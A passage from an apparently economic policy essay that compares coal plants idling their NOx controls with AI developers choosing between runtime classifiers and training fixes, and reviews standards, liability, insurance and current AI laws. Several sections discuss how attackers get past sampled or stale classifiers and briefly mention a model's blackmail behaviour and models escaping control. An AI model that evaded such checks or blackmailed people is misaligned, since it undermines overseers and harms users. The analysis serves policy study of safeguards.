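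People downwind were also harmed. Fowlie found that plants emitted a larger share of the permitted pollution in states where air quality problems tended to be worse. The 2005 version of the paper includes an estimate that emitting 11 tons of NOx a day in Maryland instead of North Carolina could cause about one more death every ten days. For comparison, SCR cut an average unit's emissions by 12 tons a day.

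### Equipment that plants stopped running

Between 1998 and 2014, the number of coal units with SCR in the eastern trading region rose from 6 to 250. Yet those with SCR emitted more NOx for the same amount of fuel at the end of that period than in the middle. McNevin (2015), in *Recent increases in nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from coal-fired electric generating units*, attributed this to the cost of emitting a ton of NOx relative to the cost of removing one.

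| Trading programme | Allowance price per ton of NOx | Ammonia price per ton |
|---|---|---|
| 1999–2002 | Mostly below $1,000 after a spike in the first year | $100–200 |
| 2003–2008 | About $2,000 on average | About $340 |
| 2009–2014 | $6,650 at the start, below $100 from August 2011 | About $470 |

An owner with no other obligation saves money by running SCR only when an allowance costs more than removing a ton of NOx. Allowances lost their value because there were too many of them. Companies carried 275,367 unused allowances into the programme that began in 2009, and EPA made another 199,997 available.

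McNevin assumed that it takes a ton of ammonia to remove a ton of NOx. It takes less, because one molecule of ammonia removes one molecule of NOx and ammonia molecules are lighter. EPA's *EGU NOX Mitigation Strategies Final Rule TSD* (2021) puts the figure at 0.57 tons. At $470 a ton, the ammonia would cost about $270 per ton of NOx removed. EPA (2015) had estimated the cost of the chemicals at about $500. Both figures are well above $100, so the argument still holds.

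An owner who idles an SCR system or runs it only partially could save more than the price of the ammonia. EPA estimated in 2021 that bringing a partly used system up to full operation would cost $800 or less per ton of NOx at about 90% of units, counting chemicals and catalyst. For an idle system, it estimated $1,600 per ton, because the owner also has to pay for labour, maintenance and power for the fans.

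Many owners cut back on using their SCR equipment. Among the SCR units on the list of the 200 largest emitters, the average emission rate in 2014 was 3.3 times each unit's best season on record. One unit emitted 0.355 pounds of NOx per million Btu of fuel before it had SCR, 0.039 pounds in its best year, and 0.367 pounds in 2014. A best season is a demanding benchmark because the catalyst may have been new, and EPA prefers to use the third-best. But worn catalyst is unlikely to explain that unit's ninefold rise.

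McNevin estimated that plants released more than 290,000 tons of avoidable NOx over the summers of 2010 to 2014. If owners saved $700 on each ton by using a $100 allowance instead of spending $800 to remove it, they saved about $200 million in total. The trading rules permitted this as long as the owners held enough allowances. Total NOx emissions from power plants were still falling, because electricity companies were burning more gas and less coal.

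McNevin also attributes the cutback partly to cheap gas. The price of gas for power plants fell by 77% between June 2008 and April 2012, which made it harder for coal plants to compete. Demand for electricity was shrinking slightly, and ammonia had become more expensive. All this left coal plants with less income and a stronger reason to save on chemicals.

These pressures can't easily explain why some plants kept their controls running. Coal plants in western states, outside the trading programme, had low emission rates in 2014, as did those in some eastern states. McNevin attributes this to operating permits that effectively required SCR use. But in Pennsylvania and New York, every operating SCR unit had cut back.

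McNevin inferred at least some of the permit limits from the low emissions they were supposed to explain, which makes the comparison weaker than if it had started from the text of each permit. Still, the timing, the prices and the differences between states all fit the same explanation, and few owners would spend $270 on ammonia to save a $100 allowance unless something else required them to.

The problem outlasted that trading programme. In summer 2019, according to EPA (2020), SCR units in Pennsylvania averaged 0.130 pounds of NOx per million Btu, compared with 0.060 in Maryland, 0.082 in Delaware and 0.108 in New Jersey. In its *OTC Recommendation for Establishing Daily Limits for Coal-Fired EGUs in Pennsylvania* (2020), the Ozone Transport Commission asked EPA to make Pennsylvania set daily limits, so that plants would run their existing controls every day of the ozone season. The Maryland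 Department of the Environment had earlier recommended limits on 30-day averages. A daily limit is harder to get round, because an owner can meet a 30-day average while running the controls lightly on the few hot days when ozone is worst.

### Add-on controls and cleaner processes

Factories can also choose between treating pollution after they create it, using end-of-pipe controls such as SCR or a chimney filter, and changing the process to produce less of it, which is called cleaner production. An AI output filter resembles an end-of-pipe control, while a training fix resembles cleaner production.

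*End‐of‐pipe or cleaner production?* (Frondel, Horbach and Rennings, 2007) uses a survey of environmental investments at facilities in seven countries, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Of these facilities, 76.8% reported investing mainly in cleaner production. The paper uses a discrete choice model, the same general method as Fowlie's, to identify factors associated with each type of investment. Regulation and strict environmental policy mattered more for end-of-pipe controls, while cost savings and environmental management systems tended to favour cleaner production.

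This makes sense if a cleaner process also uses less energy or wastes less material, because the factory then has a reason to adopt it even without a rule. A chimney filter saves neither, so a factory mostly buys one when a rule requires it. The survey can't prove this explanation because it relies on self-reported data and shows only correlations. A facility that invests "mainly" in cleaner production might also spend very little on either that or filters.

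AI developers' behaviour partly fits the pattern. They added many of their largest runtime checks when a model crossed a risk threshold or a government intervened. But a training fix rarely saves money the way a cleaner factory process does. It mainly saves the cost of the runtime check it replaces, and cheaper classifiers have removed most of that saving. Frondel and colleagues suggest encouraging cleaner production by widening the cost gap between the two types of technology, such as by charging for waste and energy. The gap in AI has been narrowing, which should make developers more willing to rely on filters.

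### How far the comparison holds for AI

McNevin's finding that owners may stop running a safeguard they have bought applies well to AI developers, because they can save money the same way. A developer could cut the cost of a classifier without removing it by checking only a sample of traffic, much as a power plant can inject less ammonia. It could also put off retraining the classifier as attackers learn to get past it, much as a plant can put off replacing its catalyst. Published lists of safety measures mostly show what a company had installed when it released a model, and give little idea of how fully it ran them a year later.

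Cutbacks like these are much harder to detect in AI. McNevin could find idle equipment in public data because a plant's NOx emissions rise as soon as it cuts back on pollution controls. Serious misuse of AI is rare, and attackers hide it. Suppose ten serious attacks a year succeed when a classifier runs fully and twenty when it runs at half strength, and the developer learns of one in ten. It would learn of one attack in the first case and two in the second, and could easily attribute the difference to chance. Records of how much traffic each check covered would show the change immediately, but outsiders rarely see them.

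Even an outsider who noticed a change might not know the reason for it. When OpenAI relaxes the heavy checking it often uses at launch, for example, it may be trying to save money or to spare users false refusals. A power plant can't claim that using less ammonia benefits its customers, since they get the same electricity either way.

The average price of ammonia rose by more than a third from one trading programme to the next, while the cost of an AI safety check has fallen quickly. A cheaper check gives a developer less reason to switch it off, but a big company can still save a lot by doing so. On the earlier estimate, a 1% overhead would have cost Anthropic about $33 million in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, dropping the check would save about $130 million a year, roughly two thirds of what all the coal plants together saved in five summers.

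Whether a company runs a check also depends on what it pays for leaving the check off. For the coal plants, this was the price of an allowance, which fell by more than 98% in under three years while the pollution remained as harmful as before. An AI developer usually pays no set price for an unchecked query, but it risks lawsuits, bad publicity or government action. That risk could also fall, for example if several years pass without a major incident. The check might then look like a waste of money even if it had prevented such incidents.

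Fowlie's result needs more adjustment to apply to AI. Developers resemble the coal plants in competitive markets, because no commission sets AI prices to cover their costs, and start-ups probably do avoid large upfront payments. But for the largest developers, trouble recovering the money is unlikely to decide the choice between training fixes and runtime measures. A $10 million training fix is a small expense for Anthropic, whereas a $50 million retrofit was a serious burden for a power company with poor credit.

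The short life of AI models matters more. The coal units in Fowlie's data were more than 40 years old on average, and a new model may replace an old one within months. Fowlie's model spreads an installation cost over the $T$ years that the owner expects to benefit from it, at an interest rate $r$, by multiplying the cost by

$$l = \frac{r(1+r)^T}{(1+r)^T - 1}$$

At 10% interest, a $10 million investment that lasts 20 years costs $1.2 million a year. The same investment costs $2.6 million a year if it lasts five years, and $11 million if it lasts one. Consistent with this, the 2005 estimates show that installation costs deterred owners more at older plants, which had fewer years left to use the equipment. A developer that replaces its models every year should be even more reluctant to pay for a fix that it can't reuse.

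Partial use also does more damage in AI than it does at a power plant. If a plant runs its SCR 90% of the time, it still removes about 90% of the NOx that it would remove at full use, because NOx doesn't wait for the hours when the equipment is off. An attacker can keep trying. If a developer saves money by checking a random 90% of requests, each attempt has a 10% chance of going unchecked, and the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts does so is

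$$1 - 0.9^k$$

With 22 attempts, this is about 90%. The developer could limit the damage by suspending accounts after a few blocked requests, but that would also suspend some chemists and security engineers, and an attacker could open new accounts.

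## How regulation and liability tilt the choice

Coal plants mostly kept their NOx controls running where a permit effectively required it, and often cut back where they could use cheap allowances instead. The form of a rule would probably affect AI developers' choices too. Developers will install output filters if a law requires them, but if the law instead makes developers pay for harm, they will look for the least expensive option, whether that is a filter, a training fix or both.

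### Requiring a method

A technology standard requires a particular method or device. Goulder and Parry, in *Instrument Choice in Environmental Policy* (2008), point out that a rule requiring end-of-pipe treatment gives a firm no reason to switch to cleaner inputs, and a rule requiring particular inputs gives it no reason to treat its emissions. A law that required output classifiers would similarly push AI developers toward runtime measures, while one that required filtered training data would push them toward training fixes. A developer that had found a better method would still have to pay for the required one.

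Customers would probably pay most of the cost of a required classifier, because it would raise every developer's marginal cost at once. But the price would not include the harm from attacks the classifier misses, so people would use the service more than if they had to pay for both. For example, if the classifier costs 0.02 cents per query and missed attacks do an average of 0.05 cents of harm per query, the price would rise to cover only the 0.02 cents.

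Technology standards are popular partly because inspectors can check them. Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), gives the example of open-pit mines that pollute nearby waterways. Nobody can easily record how much pollution seeps into the ground, but an inspector can see whether a mine has adopted a given technology. Similarly, an inspector could find a classifier in a developer's software, but nobody can count the attacks that went undetected. Since the developer might later cut back on the classifier, as coal plants did with their equipment, the inspector would also need logs showing how much traffic the classifier checked. The inspector could check a data filter once for each model, by rerunning it on a sample of the training text.

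Coglianese and Lazer (2003) argue in *Management-Based Regulation* that technology standards suit industries whose firms operate similarly and whose technology changes slowly. AI development meets neither condition. A law passed in early 2025 might have required separate classifiers for prompts and answers, since Anthropic had just shown that they worked. A year later, the law could still have required developers to use that design, with an overhead of about 24%, when a different design needed about 1%.

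### Requiring a result

A performance standard requires a result and leaves the method to the firm. A power plant can meet a limit on its emission rate by changing fuel, cleaning its exhaust or both. An AI developer might have to show that no more than one in 1,000 attempts to get weapons instructions succeeds. It would choose the cheapest way to pass. For a service with many queries, that is more likely to be a training fix than a runtime measure.

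Whether the standard is neutral depends on what the government tests. If testers use the service as a customer would, both the model's training and the classifiers around it help it pass. If they test the model without the classifiers, only the training counts. That test makes sense for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can leave out the classifiers. But applying it to every developer would also push those whose models can't be downloaded toward training fixes.

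The testing could be expensive. If every attempt has the same chance of success, testers need about 3,000 failed attempts in a row to be 95% confident that the chance is below one in 1,000. Real attackers learn from their failures and share what works, so even that would not prove much about the chance of success next month. Coglianese and Lazer consider performance standards practical only when the government can measure results at a reasonable cost. A regulator could probably measure how often a chatbot reveals personal information, but it would struggle to measure how much a model adds to the risk of a biological attack.

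Regulators can lower the cost of a performance standard for a pollutant such as NOx by letting some firms miss it if they buy credits from firms that do better than required. This would work badly for AI misuse because, unlike with pollution, an attacker can choose to target the developer that bought credits instead of improving its safeguards.

### Requiring a plan

Coglianese and Lazer think the case for a management-based rule is strongest when firms differ a lot and the government can't easily measure their results. Such a rule requires each firm to plan and document its own controls. The US Department of Agriculture adopted one for meat and poultry plants in 1996. A plant has to identify the hazards at each stage of processing, find the points where it can control them, and set a limit for each point. It must also say what it will do when it exceeds a limit. Inspectors can read the plant's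 records and take their own samples, but the plant doesn't need advance approval for its plan.

An AI developer under a similar rule might treat its training data, its later training, users' prompts and the model's answers as separate control points. For answers, it might promise to retrain its classifier whenever the classifier misses more than 1% of known attacks. The rule leaves the choice of measures open. It could even lead a developer to discover a training fix, because the developer has to pay for the search even if it expects to find nothing. But a classifier generates logs every day, while a training fix may produce one report per model, so a developer that wants plenty of evidence to show inspectors may prefer the classifier.

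Planning is mostly a fixed cost, so it burdens small developers more. Its effect depends on whether the firm has to carry out its plan. Massachusetts requires companies that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but does not require them to follow the plan. Under such a rule, an AI developer could document an excellent classifier without ever using it. Federal rules on chemical accidents are stricter. Inspectors can arrive unannounced to check whether a company has followed its own plan, and the EPA has experimented with private auditors, including engineers who work for insurers.

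Evidence from environmental policy suggests expecting only modest gains from management-based strategies. Coglianese and Nash's *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* found that these strategies can reduce pollution, but probably not by enough, or reliably enough, for society to depend mainly on them.

### Charging for harm or for use

A charge makes a firm pay a set amount for each unit of harm. It doesn't favour any method, because a developer avoids the same charge whether a classifier or a training fix prevents the harm. The developer pays the charge and the cost of its safeguards, then passes some of both on to customers.

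In 12 of 14 simulation studies that Goulder and Parry cite, charges or tradable permits would have cut pollution at 40–95% lower cost than less flexible rules. They expect a smaller advantage when firms are alike, when the charge has little effect on prices, or when firms must eliminate nearly all their pollution. AI developers differ, but the other two conditions may often apply. A classifier with a 1% overhead barely changes the price of an answer, and for weapons instructions the aim is to stop nearly every attack. A charge on AI harm would therefore probably save less, compared with less flexible rules, than the charges and permits in most of those studies.

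Weitzman worked out when a charge does better than a fixed limit if the regulator is unsure what compliance will cost. Let $\Delta$ be the expected advantage of the charge. Then, approximately,

$$\Delta = \frac{\sigma^2}{2(C'')^2}\,(B'' + C'')$$

Here $\sigma^2$ measures the regulator's uncertainty about the marginal cost of safety, and $C''$ is the rate at which that cost rises as a developer adds safety. $B''$ is the rate at which the marginal benefit changes. It is zero or negative because extra safety usually becomes less valuable as a service gets safer. The charge is better when $C''$ is larger than the absolute value of $B''$. If $C''$ is 2, for example, a charge is better when $B''$ is −1 and a limit is better when it is −4.

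A developer facing a charge adds safety only until the next improvement costs more than the charge it avoids. If the regulator has misjudged that cost, it gets more or less safety than it expected. The error does little damage if each successful attack is about as harmful as the last, but it could be disastrous if a country's emergency teams can handle ten serious cyberattacks a month and not twenty. So the formula favours a limit over a charge when there is a threshold like this, and great harm from each attack is not enough on its own.

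Weitzman's result assumes that the regulator can't keep adjusting the charge, that costs and benefits follow simple curves near the target, and that surprises in costs are unrelated to surprises in benefits. The last assumption may well be wrong for AI. A new kind of jailbreak could make safety both more expensive and more valuable, and a developer facing a fixed charge would respond to the higher cost by providing less protection just when people needed more. Weitzman showed that this kind of link strengthens the case for a limit. Having many firms with unrelated costs strengthens the case for a charge, because the firms with the lowest costs then provide most of the protection. That argument may be weaker for the most advanced AI developers, which are few and use similar technology.

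The main practical problem with a charge on harm is measuring the harm. A government could easily collect a charge on each query instead. But a developer would pay the same whether or not it checked the query, so the charge would reduce use without encouraging either kind of safety measure.

Combining the charge with a technology standard could partly solve this problem. Goulder and Parry describe research on cars in which a required emissions control plus a gasoline tax worked nearly as well as taxing emissions directly. The control reduces pollution per mile, and the tax reduces miles driven. A similar AI policy might require a classifier and charge 0.05 cents per query for the harm the classifier misses. The comparison is weak, though, because every mile driven pollutes, while most queries harm nobody. The charge would discourage some students but hardly any attackers.

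### Paying for safety with subsidies

A government could also use taxpayers' money to pay developers to prevent harm. In theory, paying a firm for each unit of pollution it prevents gives it the same reason to cut pollution as charging it for each unit it emits, but the payment also makes the industry more profitable, which attracts too many firms. For AI, the government would have to estimate how much harm would have happened without the payment. If it paid for each blocked attack, a developer could earn more by blocking harmless requests and counting them as attacks.

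Research grants avoid some of these problems. Another reason to offer them is that a company can't keep all the benefit of a method it develops, because other companies copy it. According to Goulder and Parry, many studies suggest that innovation in general is worth several times as much to society as to the innovator. This seems to apply to AI safety research, since anyone can read how O'Brien's team filtered its data or how Anthropic built its probe.

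Research grants reduce fixed costs, so they favour training fixes, though they can also pay for the design of cheaper classifiers. Free computing for safety checks would reduce the cost per query and favour runtime measures. The government could check a research grant by requiring the developer to publish its results, but it would need continuing records of what the developer ran to check a computing subsidy.

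### Liability for harm

Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less care than the courts require. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) showed that both rules can lead a company to take the right amount of care, but that negligence can lead it to do too much of a risky activity.

Shavell's example is a taxi company whose drivers sometimes hit pedestrians. If the company takes the care that the law requires, it doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen. Its fares leave them out, so people take too many taxi rides. In the model, each unit of output costs $c(x)$ to produce with care $x$ and causes expected accident losses of $l(x)$. In a competitive market the price is

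$$p = c(x) + l(x)$$

under strict liability, but only $c(x)$ under negligence if the company meets the standard. Suppose an AI answer costs 0.2 cents, a classifier costs 0.02 cents, and the remaining harm averages 0.05 cents. The price is then 0.27 cents under strict liability and 0.22 cents under negligence. Customers pay for the remaining harm under strict liability, while the victims bear it under negligence.

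The result depends on harm rising in proportion to activity and on victims being able to do little to protect themselves. The first condition is doubtful for AI because doubling the number of birthday poems a model writes, for example, will not double the number of cyberattacks. A charge per query is doubtful for the same reason. The condition is more realistic for mistakes in ordinary use, such as bad medical advice that leads a user to infect someone else.

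Shavell also argued that a company will neglect anything that helps prevent accidents but that courts leave out of the standard of care, such as research into safer technology. After an attack, a court could learn from logs whether a classifier was running, but it would find it much harder to decide whether the company should have spent another $10 million looking for a better way to train the model. Negligence law would therefore probably favour runtime measures over better training, unless courts began to judge training methods too. Strict liability doesn't have this bias, because the court needs to establish only that the company caused the harm.

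Liability of either kind works only if a company expects to be sued and can afford to pay. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, lets $x$ be a company's spending on care, $p(x)$ the chance of an accident, $h$ the harm, $q$ the chance that a victim sues, and $y$ the company's assets. Society wants the company to minimise $x + p(x)h$, but the company minimises

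$$x + p(x)\,q\min(h, y)$$

Suppose a start-up with $100 million could cause $1 billion of harm, and there is a 50% chance that it would be sued. It then chooses its safeguards as if the harm were only $50 million. *Liability for accidents* (Shavell 2008) notes that courts can make up for a low chance of a lawsuit by raising damages to the harm divided by the probability of a suit. This would not help here, because the start-up can't pay even the original amount. Governments can instead require companies to hold a minimum level of assets, or make another company that has some control over the start-up pay for the harm. A large developer that had to pay for its customers' accidents would have a strong reason to make them keep their classifiers on.

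*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) considers two factors besides ability to pay and the chance of a lawsuit: whether companies or regulators know more about the risk, and the cost of running the system. Developers know more than regulators about their own models, which is a point in favour of liability. Lawsuits take place only after harm, so they can be cheaper overall than constant inspection, but each one is expensive. Some estimates put legal and other administrative costs at a dollar or more for every dollar victims receive.

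A hospital attacked with AI-written code may never learn which model wrote it, so the chance of a successful lawsuit is probably low for many kinds of misuse. It is higher when the victim can tell which model was involved, as when a chatbot reproduces most of a newspaper article.

### One developer under three rules

A hypothetical example shows how a developer's choice of safeguards depends on the rule. Without safeguards, the developer's service causes an average of 0.25 cents of harm per query. The developer can use either or both of the following safeguards.

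- A classifier costs $2 million to build and 0.02 cents per query to run, including the value of false refusals. It prevents 80% of the harm.
- A training fix costs $10 million a year, because the developer replaces its model annually, and adds nothing per query. It prevents 60% of the harm.

Using both the classifier and the training fix prevents 92%, assuming the fix stops the same share of the attacks the classifier misses as it does of all attacks. The table shows the developer's cheapest choice in its first year under a technology standard, a performance standard and a charge equal to the harm.

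| Queries a year | Must use a classifier | Must prevent at least 60% of harm | Pays for all remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Classifier | Classifier | Neither |
| 20 billion | Classifier | Classifier | Classifier |
| 100 billion | Classifier | Training fix | Both |

Under the performance standard, the developer switches to the training fix at 40 billion queries, where the classifier's total cost also reaches $10 million. Under the charge, it adds the classifier at about 1.1 billion queries and the training fix at about 33 billion. Below 1.1 billion, building a classifier costs more than the harm it would prevent.

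At 100 billion queries, the loose performance standard leads to the highest total of spending and harm. The training fix costs only $10 million but leaves $100 million of harm, for a total of $110 million. The total is $72 million under the technology standard and $52 million under the charge. Raising the performance standard to 90% would make the large developer use both measures, as the charge does. But it would also make a developer with a billion queries spend $12.2 million to prevent $2.3 million of harm.

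Strict liability gives the same result as the charge if the developer always pays for the harm. If victims recover only a fifth of their losses, the large developer drops the classifier and keeps the training fix, because the classifier costs $20 million to run and saves it only $16 million in damages. Weak liability can therefore lead a developer to drop some safeguards and keep others.

### Paying for safeguards through contracts and insurance

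A company can sometimes get its customers to run a safeguard by promising to cover their legal losses if they do. For example, if someone sues a customer for copyright infringement over text or code from Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, Microsoft will defend the customer and pay any damages a court awards, provided the customer has put in place the guardrails Microsoft requires.

As of April 2026, Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* also required customers to test their own products for copied material and deal with any significant, continuing copying they found. Customers had to keep a report of the results and their response, and give it to Microsoft if they made a claim. They did not have to test Microsoft's own services.

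The promise to cover copyright losses can make a filter worth running, even though it doesn't pay for the filter. Suppose a business sends 100 million queries a year and the required measures cost 0.02 cents per query, or $20,000 a year. If the business has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of losing a $50 million copyright case, the promise is worth at least $50,000 a year, which is a good reason to keep the measures on. If the chance is one in 10,000, the promise is worth only $5,000 a year on average, but a cautious business might still accept the conditions because a $50 million loss could bankrupt it.

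Microsoft takes on the legal risk and can recover the expected cost through its prices, while the customer pays for the testing and bears the loss from any answers the guardrails spoil. Microsoft spends little on checking because it needs the report only after a claim. However, a careless customer may not discover that its report is inadequate until it is sued.

These conditions mostly encourage measures outside the model, because a business that rents a model usually can't change how Microsoft or OpenAI trained it. But the promise gives Microsoft a reason to prefer models whose training makes them copy less, because it would have fewer claims to pay across all its customers.

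This arrangement suits copyright unusually well because the owner of a copied article can recognise it, has a reason to sue and may win an amount that Microsoft can pay. A promise to cover lawsuits is worth much less to a customer when victims are unlikely to trace the harm.

Liability insurance can reward safeguards in a similar way. In Shavell's account, an insurer that can observe how careful a company is will charge a premium equal to the expected claims, $p(x)h$. The company then minimises its spending on care plus the premium, $x + p(x)h$, which also minimises the total cost to society if the company pays for all the harm it does. Suppose a classifier reduces the yearly chance of a $20 million claim from 2% to 0.5%. A fair premium falls from $400,000 to $100,000, and the $300,000 saved would pay to run the classifier on 1.5 billion queries at 0.02 cents each.

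If an insurer can't observe how careful a company is, full insurance would remove most of the company's reason to be careful. Shavell explains that companies then typically buy only partial cover, so that they still lose money when something goes wrong. An insurer could use a classifier's logs to check that it is running, but would have to keep checking, because the company could switch it off after buying the policy. A training fix is harder to undo, but the insurer would need expert tests to tell whether it worked. An insurer might therefore offer a discount for either, but require different evidence for each.

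Insurance can't create an incentive to use safeguards where liability provides none. If nobody is likely to sue over a kind of harm, the premium for covering it will be low with or without safeguards. An insurer may also decline to cover a risk that could affect all its customers at once, such as a new jailbreak that works on a model they all use.

### Whether policy should favour one kind of measure

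The case for favouring training is that a training fix stays with the model, even if someone steals or downloads the weights, and a developer can't cut back on it later to save money. Without help, developers are also likely to spend too little on training research, because rivals can copy it and courts may ignore it. But regulators can't yet tell reliably whether a training fix will work in new situations, so a rule that rewarded training could easily reward a narrow fix like the one Anthropic first used against blackmail. The shortage of research is a better argument for grants than for requiring a particular training method.

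One argument for requiring runtime measures is that inspectors can check them in logs and developers can update them quickly. However, a requirement could drive attackers to models without them. Goulder and Parry describe how pollution rules in one place can move production to another by raising prices. Attackers have a stronger reason to move, because classifiers block their requests outright. The requirement would therefore lose value as open-weight models catch up with closed ones.

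Economists like neutral rules because developers know their own costs better than a regulator does. The hypothetical developer needed no safeguard at one size, a classifier at another and both at a third, and only the charge led it to the cheapest result each time. But the charge worked because the example assumed that everyone knew the harm per query. Without a good measure of harm, a neutral rule favours whatever does well on the available test, and a developer may spend its money on passing that test.

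The case for neutrality is strongest for harm that is common, traceable and small enough for the developer to pay for, such as copied articles or leaked addresses. For rare disasters, neither tests nor lawsuits are likely to give developers the right incentive, so a government probably has to require specific safeguards, even though it will sometimes choose the wrong ones. Requiring both kinds of safeguards for the most dangerous abilities would limit the damage from a wrong choice, but would waste some money.

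Shavell's 1983 model supports combining a minimum standard with liability in cases between these extremes. A regulator that can't see how risky each company is has to set one standard for all of them, which is too strict for some and too lax for others. Liability leads the riskier companies to do more than the minimum, so the regulator can set it lower. This works only if companies expect to pay a large enough share of the harm. If they are unlikely to be sued, or could never afford the damages, then in the model liability adds nothing and companies do only what the standard requires.

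## What current AI laws and codes require

Most AI laws in force in December 2026 let developers choose between training fixes and runtime measures. The European and American rules for the most advanced models are mainly management-based, meaning a company plans how it will control the most serious risks and must then follow the plan. China's more specific standard sets numerical tests for training data and also requires companies to check users' prompts while a service is running.

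| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it requires | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding | "Appropriate" safeguards of any kind | Developers of the most capable models |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Whatever safeguards the developer's own plan promises | Developers of the most capable models |
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted, due to take effect in January 2027 | Much the same as California | Developers of the most capable models |
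| China's generative AI standard | In force as a recommended standard | Both training fixes and runtime measures | Companies that offer AI services to the public |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals | Not law | Evaluations, with power to block dangerous models | Developers of the most capable models |

### The EU's list of safeguards

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risk" of their most capable general-purpose models, such as the risk that a model helps someone make a chemical weapon. It presumes that a model carries such risk if training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, about 320 times as many as each of O'Brien's models needed. The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, with the European Commission to start enforcing them a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

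The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter, published as Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), promise safeguards that are "appropriate" and "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The chapter's examples, none of them compulsory, include filtering training data, training a model to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, and limiting access to vetted users. A developer could rely on training alone if it could show that the remaining risk was acceptable, but this would be hard to show for weapons risks because attackers keep finding ways past trained refusals.

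The safeguards must also suit how the company releases the model. Filters on the company's own servers don't cover downloaded copies of an open-weight model, so open-weight developers probably have more reason under the Code to use safeguards added through training, especially ones that survive further training, even though the list doesn't favour any type of safeguard.

The Code takes some account of cost. Its introduction recognises methods that achieve equal or better safety with "greater efficiency" as an advance. Replacing a classifier that has a 24% overhead with an equally protective one that has a 1% overhead would fit that description, but saving the same money by accepting weaker protection would not. Senior managers must also oversee whether the people responsible for managing these risks have suitable resources, including computing power, though the Code sets no minimum amount.

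Before releasing a model, a signatory must send a report to the EU's AI Office. The report must compare the model's risks when safeguards are in place with its risks when testers have drawn out its full abilities. It must also describe each safeguard's limitations. If the tests are good, the office could learn from the report how much protection the safeguards add. Anthropic's study measured this in a similar way, by testing Claude with and without classifiers.

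The wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Mistral among the code's signatories as of January 2026. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed, but the AI Act still binds companies that haven't signed the code. A signature is weak evidence of which safety measures a company runs, since Mistral and xAI received an F in the 2026 AI Safety Index.

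### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It followed the governor's veto of a stricter bill, SB 1047, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company applies "mitigations", but the law does not name any. A company can promise a classifier, filtered training data or both, and must then do what it promised.

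The full duties apply to companies that have used more than $10^{26}$ operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Smaller companies above the computing threshold have lighter duties, such as publishing basic facts about each model and reporting serious incidents.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out many harms that runtime filters target. To qualify, a single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage. It must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a model escaping control, or a cyberattack or other serious crime in which the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal directs a chatbot step by step to break into a hospital's computers, the attack probably falls outside the definition, however much damage it does. Anthropic's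 cybersecurity classifiers block many requests of that kind, but SB 53 gives the company little reason to do so.

New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. When it and SB 53 were still bills, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that both would require companies to publish their protocols for assessing and reducing risk. The report also noted that state proposals had moved from liability towards transparency since SB 1047. New York enacted the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law.

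The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The rapid fall in the cost of Anthropic's classifiers supports this argument. However, a transparency law relies on customers, journalists and later legislators to notice and object when a developer commits to very little in its plan.

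### China's numerical tests

China's rules cover companies that offer generative AI to the public, including those with small models. In February 2024, a national standards committee issued *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (TC260-003), which companies use to assess a service before registering it with the authorities. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, succeeded it on November 1, 2025. The newer standard is formally a recommendation, but a company that ignored it would probably struggle to register.

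The 2024 document set these tests:

| What the company tests | Sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| A source of training data | A random sample | No more than 5% illegal or harmful content |
| Training data, checked by people | At least 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | At least 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | At least 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
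| Questions the model should refuse | At least 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

Much of this serves censorship. The document lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", and also covers discrimination, privacy and commercial wrongdoing. Passing the tests is weak evidence that a model couldn't help someone build a biological weapon.

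The document also required the company to check user input in every conversation, using keywords, classifiers or similar methods. If a user entered prohibited content three times in a row or five times in a day, the company had to take action such as suspending that user's service. When monitoring revealed a problem with the model, the company had to improve it through further training.

A company can test its training data once and reuse the result, but the input checks cost money on every query. It also had to employ enough monitoring staff to match the scale of the service, so its labour costs would rise with use too. These requirements leave companies much less room than the European and American rules do to replace a runtime measure with a training fix.

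The limit on refusals stops a company from passing the safety tests by refusing everything. The other rules mostly don't address excessive refusals. The 5% limit is 100 times the 0.05% of ordinary traffic that Anthropic's 2026 system flagged, but the Chinese test uses questions on subjects close to forbidden ones, where a filter is more likely to make mistakes.

### Whether anyone checks that a measure stays on

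A developer that promises a classifier in its California framework and then switches it off breaks the law, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. On the earlier estimate, dropping a check with a 1% overhead would save Anthropic about $130 million a year. SB 53 does not specify how to count violations, so the maximum penalty for a year without the check could be $1 million if a court treated it as one violation, or $365 million, more than the saving, if it counted each day separately.

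A developer can also change its promise, but it must publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. Dropping a check quietly is therefore risky, while a developer that does so openly faces few consequences beyond damage to its reputation.

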